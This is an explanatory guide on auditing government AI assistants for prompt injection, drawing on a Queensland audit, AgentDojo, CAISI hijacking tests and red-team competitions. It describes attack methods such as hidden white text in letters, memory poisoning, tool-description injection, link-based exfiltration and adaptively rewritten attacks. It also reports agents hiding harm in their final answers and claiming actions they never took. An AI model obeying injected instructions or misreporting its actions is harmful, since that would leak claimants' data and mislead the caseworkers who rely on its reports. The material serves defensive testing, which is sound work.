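The omission is understandable in an audit of ethical risks, and the Queensland Audit Office did not claim to have tested QChat's security. But a false summary can lead to an unfair decision, which is an ethical risk. When one team assesses AI ethics and another assesses cyber security, each can assume that the other is responsible for prompt injection. Queensland had this division across its whole government. A central unit monitored cyber security across agencies, but the customer services department knew little about which AI systems agencies were using, and its regular survey of their digital systems did not cover AI. The transport department had no central list of its own AI systems either.

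Both departments agreed to every recommendation addressed to them. The transport department agreed to improve its governance, keep better track of its AI systems, monitor QChat and train staff in a more structured way. The customer services department agreed to give agencies the content safety information, evaluate its AI policy, learn more about how agencies use AI, and clarify when they should assess ethical risks. The auditors also recommended that all public bodies assess the ethical risks of their AI systems, but none of these recommendations requires agencies to test for prompt injection.

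The audit gave more figures for the roadside cameras. Their AI made 208.4 million assessments for possible phone and seatbelt offences in 2024 and sent 2.7 million for human review. The contract set accuracy targets for the vendor, and officials reviewed its performance every quarter. For QChat, the auditors reported how many people used it and how often, but not how many of its summaries were wrong.

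Other audits have focused on conventional controls. According to iTnews, the Australian National Audit Office has criticised federal agencies for falling short of the Essential Eight's patching and hardening requirements. Such a review can show that the computer running an assistant is out of date, but not whether the assistant follows instructions in a letter it reads.

Public audit reports also don't include everything that auditors and agencies have tested. GOV-10, a principle the Australian Signals Directorate added in March 2026, recommends that organisations limit what they disclose about the design and operation of their systems. An agency might therefore have good reason to leave a successful attack on its assistant out of a published report. It could still publish the date of its last injection test, who carried it out and whether the agency has fixed any problems it revealed.

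## How an audit should test an assistant's controls

An auditor can ask whether a control exists, whether the agency has configured it as stated, and whether it stops the harm. A good answer to one question can lead the auditor to miss a bad answer to the next. Suppose a benefits agency tells its auditors that its assistant never displays outside links or images.

| Question | Evidence | What this evidence could miss |
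|---|---|---|
| Does the control exist? | The agency's policy and the vendor's documentation | A setting that nobody turned on |
| Is it configured as stated? | The setting on caseworkers' accounts, and a test answer containing an ordinary link | Links in a form the software does not recognise |
| Does it stop the harm? | Repeated attempts to get a dummy record out of a test copy | Attacks the auditors did not think of |

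Before EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot would have passed the first two checks, because its software removed links written in the most common form. Only a tester who tried the less common form would have found the gap.

### AgentDojo and the US government's hijacking tests

Much of the method for answering the third question comes from research on agents. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and attacker goals, such as emailing a security code to an outsider. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 cases (40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9).

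In each case, the attacker's text is somewhere an outsider could have put it, such as the body of an email. The agent attempts the user's task, and code then compares the mailbox or bank account before and after. The researchers decided against using an LLM as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They also ran all 97 user tasks without attacks, because an agent that does nothing would be secure without being useful.

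Small details of an attack considerably changed its success rate. Against GPT-4o, an attack that addressed the model and the user by their correct names succeeded 47.7 percent of the time. Getting either name wrong reduced the rate to about 23 percent. Agencies often announce which assistant they have bought, so auditors should assume the attacker knows which one it is. Injections worked best near the end of a tool's output.

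The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, extended AgentDojo. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted AgentDojo's attacks better than most models. With colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others it had held back. The strongest original attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, and the strongest new one 81 percent. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

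CAISI added more serious goals, including running a downloaded program and stealing files in bulk, and often achieved them. Across a mix of five goals, the average success rate rose from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25. Current models resist these attacks far better, but a test that uses only old attacks, each tried once, can still give misleading results.

### What fixed test sets miss

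AgentDojo was meant to grow as other researchers added attacks, but many developers run only the ones supplied with it. *AutoDojo* has an LLM rewrite each attack over six rounds, knowing only how often earlier versions succeeded. A real attacker redirecting payments would know that too, because they would receive the money whenever an attack worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the filter PIGuard stopped all the original attacks, but 28 percent of the rewritten ones succeeded.

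CAISI now has a private test, HijackEval, which uses synthetic emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. An auditor who used only those attacks would have recorded a perfect score. CAISI also ran an automated search for attacks tailored to each model, using one goal and one entry route. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other downloadable models tested, but fewer than the closed US models.

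People can find attacks that fixed test sets and automated searches miss. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Competitors could see the conversation before writing their attacks, an advantage few real attackers would have.

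Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, while attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. Auditors who reuse old attacks should therefore start with those that beat strong models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends red-teaming competitions particularly for models that already resist known attacks.

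Practising attacks on a small free model is a poor substitute for testing the real assistant. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks developed on small models did not transfer to GPT-5. It also found that some safety-trained models refuse to write attacks, so an audit team that relies on an AI tool should check that the tool will write them.

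Fixed tests can also contain mistakes. CAISI had to repair bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, counts any use of an attacker's tool as a successful attack, even when the tool does something harmless. Their defence, a model that removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero. They sensibly took this partly as a sign that the benchmark's attacks were too weak.

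### Map the assistant and define the prohibited outcomes

An audit of an assistant starts with a list of everything it reads, every tool it can call and every way data can leave. The agent register that ISM-2135 describes should supply much of this list, but the auditors should compare it with the running system. They should also watch a few caseworkers use the assistant, because staff may paste in material that no system diagram includes.

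Exits, the ways data can leave the system, are the easiest part to overlook. Besides emails, links and images, they include web search terms and any record an outsider can read. If the assistant can write a note that appears in a claimant's online account, an attacker can use prompt injection to send data out through that note.

The auditors and the agency should then agree on which outcomes are unacceptable. If they wait until after the test, the agency will be tempted to argue that whatever happened was not serious.

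| Prohibited outcome | How the auditors detect it |
|---|---|
| A claimant's data reaches an outsider | They record all outgoing requests and messages |
| Bank details change without confirmation | They compare the payment records before and after |
| The assistant opens another claimant's file | They read the case system's own access log |
| A summary lists a document that is not in the file | They compare the summary with the facts they planted |
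| An outsider's instruction enters the assistant's memory | They inspect the memory and start a new session |

### Seed a test copy

Auditors should work on a copy of the assistant with fictional claimants, a dummy payment system and mailboxes they control, because an audit that leaked real medical records would itself be a data breach. The copy should have the same model version, system prompt, filters and permissions as the real assistant. If a real caseworker can open 40,000 files and the test account can open only 20, the test will understate how much an attacker could steal.

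Each fictional record should contain a marker that appears nowhere else, such as a telephone number. If the marker turns up in a request to an outside server, the auditors know which record leaked. A search for markers would miss encoded data, so any unexpected outgoing request should count as a possible leak until somebody explains it.

The auditors then place test instructions in the material the assistant reads. These are harmless because the data is fictional and the destinations belong to the auditors, but the requested actions should look harmful. In AgentDojo, attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. Testing only requests for a friendly email would therefore give a poor estimate of the risk of theft. The auditors should vary the instructions' wording, their position in the document and whether a person can see them.

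Auditors also need to test every entry route separately. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put the same text either in a tool's output or in its description. Against Gemini 3 Flash, attacks succeeded 8.8 percent of the time through the output and 74.6 percent through the description. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9 and 6.8 percent. Switching routes reversed which model was more vulnerable in 35 of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 models. Testing only the output would have missed little for most of the models, but an auditor cannot tell in advance whether the agency's model is one of them.

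Testing the assistant's memory takes two sessions. *Bad Memory* (2026) points out that AgentDojo concentrates on attacks within a single session. At the benefits agency, the auditors could give the assistant a letter designed to plant a false note in its memory, close the session, remove the letter, and then ask about the claimant in a new session.

### Run ordinary tasks and score what happened

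Auditors should test the assistant with the kinds of requests staff make, including vague ones. *AutoDojo* found that vague requests make injection easier. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini with the PIGuard filter succeeded 17.3 percent of the time when users specified the whole task, and 54.2 percent of the time when the assistant had to find out from a document what to do. A caseworker might type a new address into the request, tell the assistant to use the address in the letter, or just write "deal with this letter". Auditors can check the assistant's logs to see which of these is common.

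Some runs should include several tasks in one session. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that an injection could tell an agent to wait until the user gives it a task that requires a more useful tool.

Auditors should score each test by what left the system or changed in it, because the model's answer can be misleading. In the competition, an attack usually had to cause harm without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. A model can also report sending an email that it never sent. When the harm is a false summary, auditors have to compare the summary with the facts they planted.

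An audit should also record failed attempts. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses a strict score for completed attacks and a relaxed one that also counts attempts with wrong or missing details. If the assistant tried to change a payment and software blocked the change, the control worked even though the model failed.

An attack success rate of zero may only mean the assistant was reluctant to act. In the same research, Claude Haiku 4.5 initially scored zero, but the records showed that it often put off payments when the request was unclear. The researchers then told it that it had enough information to proceed. Auditors should therefore also run the tasks without attacks and count how many the assistant completes. In tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, an injection detector reduced GPT-4o's completion rate from 83 to 41 percent.

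CAISI recommends reading the transcripts of agent tests, with help from AI tools when there are too many. Its advice concerns agents that cheat on tests, but transcripts can also reveal attacks that failed for an accidental reason, such as a broken tool. Finally, the auditors should give the agency's security team the ordinary logs and ask it to reconstruct one successful attack. This tests whether the logging that ISM-2159 recommends is detailed enough.

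### Switch safeguards off one at a time

A good overall result does not show which safeguard produced it. In *AutoDojo*, the original attacks succeeded 0.3 percent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so any defence added to that model would have seemed effective. To find out what each safeguard contributes, the auditors can repeat the attacks on the test copy with some safeguards switched off. For example, they might try to steal a fictional record 200 times in each of four configurations.

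| | Links and images blocked | Links and images allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on | 0 leaks | 9 leaks |
| Filter off | 0 leaks | 46 leaks |

Blocking links and images was enough to stop every leak in this test. The filter helped only when the block was off. If the agency had to choose between them, it should keep the block, and it should be very reluctant to treat the filter's good record as a reason to relax the block.

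Switching off one safeguard at a time can miss overlaps. If two safeguards each stop the same attack, switching off either one changes nothing, and both look unnecessary. Auditors should therefore also test each safeguard on its own. For five safeguards, this means testing 12 of the 32 possible configurations: all on, all off, five with one safeguard off, and five with only one on.

### What a success rate can show

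Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | More than 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. If every attempt at each of CAISI's five goals had a 57 percent chance of success, 25 attempts at each would almost certainly have achieved all five. The average success rate rose only to 80 percent, presumably because some goals remained difficult however often CAISI tried. But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than independent attempts would.

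Auditors also have to define what counts as an attempt. Hofer and colleagues report an average success rate of about 5 percent against GPT-5, and a 30 percent rate of at least one success in four attempts. Four attempts at 5 percent each could give 20 percent at most, so the two figures must count attempts differently. The unit also matters in the competition's results for Opus 4.5, where 0.5 percent of attempts succeeded but competitors broke the model at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

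When no attack succeeds, the true rate may still be above zero. The highest rate reasonably consistent with n failures is the value of p for which n failures in a row would have a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 300 test attacks all fail, the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. If 3,000 all fail, the limit is about 0.1 percent.

Suppose the auditors test every combination of eight entry routes, five prohibited outcomes and three wordings, which makes 120 different attacks, and run each one ten times. At a minute per run, this takes 20 hours of computer time. If the attacks fail in all 1,200 runs, applying the formula to that total gives a limit of 0.25 percent, which is too low because ten runs of the same attack are not ten independent samples of what an attacker might write. If repeats nearly always give the same result,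 the sample is effectively 120 and the limit is 2.5 percent. At a true success rate of 2.5 percent, the chance of at least one success among 50 hostile letters in a year would be about 72 percent.

Even that limit applies only to the kind of attack in the sample. Repeating AgentDojo's original attacks any number of times would not have revealed the 81 percent success rate that CAISI achieved with new ones, and adaptive attackers have broken many other defences that had near-perfect scores.

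### Test a rule by trying to break it

An attack success rate is the wrong measure for a deterministic safeguard. Suppose the payment software must refuse to change bank details until a caseworker has confirmed the new account with the claimant. The auditors could send 1,000 injected letters, see no changes and report an attack success rate below 0.3 percent. But the true rate is zero if the rule has no gap, and if it has one, an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The 1,000 letters may never have tested the gap, because most failed to influence the model.

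A better test leaves the model out. The auditors assume that the attacker controls its output completely, and send tool calls directly to the payment software. They should try to break the rule in several ways:

- change the account number after the caseworker has approved it
- make the change through another tool, such as one that imports records in bulk
- send the request through a second agent that does not pass on where the number came from
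- stop the service that checks confirmations, and see whether the software refuses the change or allows it

An auditor can test the permission rule in ISM-2157 with two requests. The first is for a file that the caseworker may open but the agent's current task does not cover. The second is for a file that the task covers but the caseworker has no right to open. If the software allows either request, the control has failed.

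The auditors should also read the code or settings that express the rule. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a way to turn written policies into checks on tool calls that software can verify without running the agent. This could cover far more cases than a tester could try by hand, but it would not show whether the written policy is sensible or whether some tool bypasses the check.

The report can then state who tried to break the rule, for how long, with what access and by which methods. "Two testers with the source code found no way past it in three days" is more informative than "99.7 percent effective".

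### When to test again

In ISM-2118, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends vulnerability assessments and penetration tests every six months and before significant changes. The control applies to systems in general, so an agency with an assistant has to decide what counts as a significant change to it.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model, system prompt or filter | All the injected instructions, and the ordinary tasks |
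| New data source | The map, and injections through that source |
| New tool or wider permissions | The map, the prohibited outcomes and every rule that covers the tool |
| Change to a rule in ordinary software | Attempts to break that rule |

Adding a tool warrants a full test even if the model has not changed, because an injected sentence that could previously cause only a false summary might now cause a payment. For a hosted model, the small weekly set of injection tests can show when a full test is needed before six months have passed.

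Auditors should keep some of their test letters secret and use them only in full tests. If the developers see every letter, they may adjust the filter until it stops those particular letters. The score would then improve without the assistant becoming much safer.

### Testing a service the agency does not control

A department that rents its assistant usually cannot copy it, read its code or switch off the vendor's filters. Cloud vendors commonly let customers test their own accounts, but forbid them to overload the service or touch other customers' data. Auditors should get written permission that specifically covers prompt injection, since the vendor's systems may otherwise treat the test as misuse and suspend the account. They can then work in a separate test account, with fictional records and a destination server they own.

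An agency is best off negotiating the terms of the audit before it signs the contract. It can ask for a test account with the same settings as the real one, permission to publish a summary of the results, and the vendor's help in testing safeguards that customers cannot switch off. If the vendor will not switch off a filter for the auditors, its engineers may agree to run the same letters without the filter while the auditors watch. If they refuse, the report should record that nobody has tested the filter's contribution.

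Evidence from vendors and other outside testers can replace some of the audit's own work. A vendor or government institute can run thousands of attacks on a model, which few agencies could do, and an independent assessor can examine the vendor's servers once for all customers. But the evidence has to match what the agency uses. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that the model might behave differently through Z.ai's service or another company's. Its security tests of closed US models used the publicly available versions and safeguards.

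The vendor's evidence cannot show which files a caseworker can open, which tools the agency has connected, or whether the agency's approval screen displays the right details, so the agency has to test these itself. It can do so even if the vendor refuses all other testing, because the agency usually controls the case system and payment software.

### Wording the finding

A useful finding includes the outcome, the entry route, the number of attempts, the versions tested, and which controls worked and which did not. "The assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection" is a poor finding because it is true of every current assistant and gives the agency nothing to fix. "No vulnerabilities found" is worse because the auditors could have spent a month attacking the assistant or one afternoon trying a published list of attacks. The published version should leave out the test instructions, but the auditors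 need to store them securely so that somebody can repeat the test.

Here is a complete finding for the benefits-letter example, with invented results.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Finding | The assistant sometimes reported missing payslips as received when a claimant's letter told it to. |
| Standard | ISM-2158 recommends preventing external content from overriding system instructions. The system prompt tells the assistant to list only documents in the case file. The agency has partly met this control. |
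| Test | In November 2026, two auditors spent three days testing a copy of the assistant with fictional claimants and the versions of the model, system prompt and filters then in use. They wrote ten instructions and put each in black type on the last page of a letter. They ran each letter 15 times with an ordinary request for a summary and payslip check. They also put each instruction in white text in a separate letter. |
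| Result | The summary listed missing payslips as received in 33 of 150 runs (22 percent). Four of the ten instructions worked at least once, and the most effective worked in 13 of 15 runs. Without the instructions, the same letters produced no false reports in 150 runs. |
| Controls that worked | The hidden-text check stopped all ten letters with white text. No fictional data left the test copy, and no records changed. When the auditors called the case-file tool directly, it refused every request for another claimant's file. |
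| Control that made little difference | With the classifier switched off, the number of false reports rose only from 33 to 35. |
| Cause | The model reads the letter and the payslip search together and writes a single account of both. |
| Consequence | A caseworker could approve a claim without evidence of earnings. Staff have approved 4,100 claims with the assistant's help since March. |
| Recommendation | By 31 January 2027, the case system should display the number of registered payslips beside the summary and refuse approval when a required payslip is missing. The agency should also search the 4,100 approved claims for missing payslips. |
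| Limits | The auditors chose the instructions, so 22 percent is not a forecast for real letters. They did not test scanned letters or stored memory. |

The agency could fix this problem without reducing the 22 percent, because the recommended rule does not depend on the summary. To check the fix, the auditors would try to approve a fictional claim with no payslips, first on the caseworker's screen and then through every other tool that can approve a claim.
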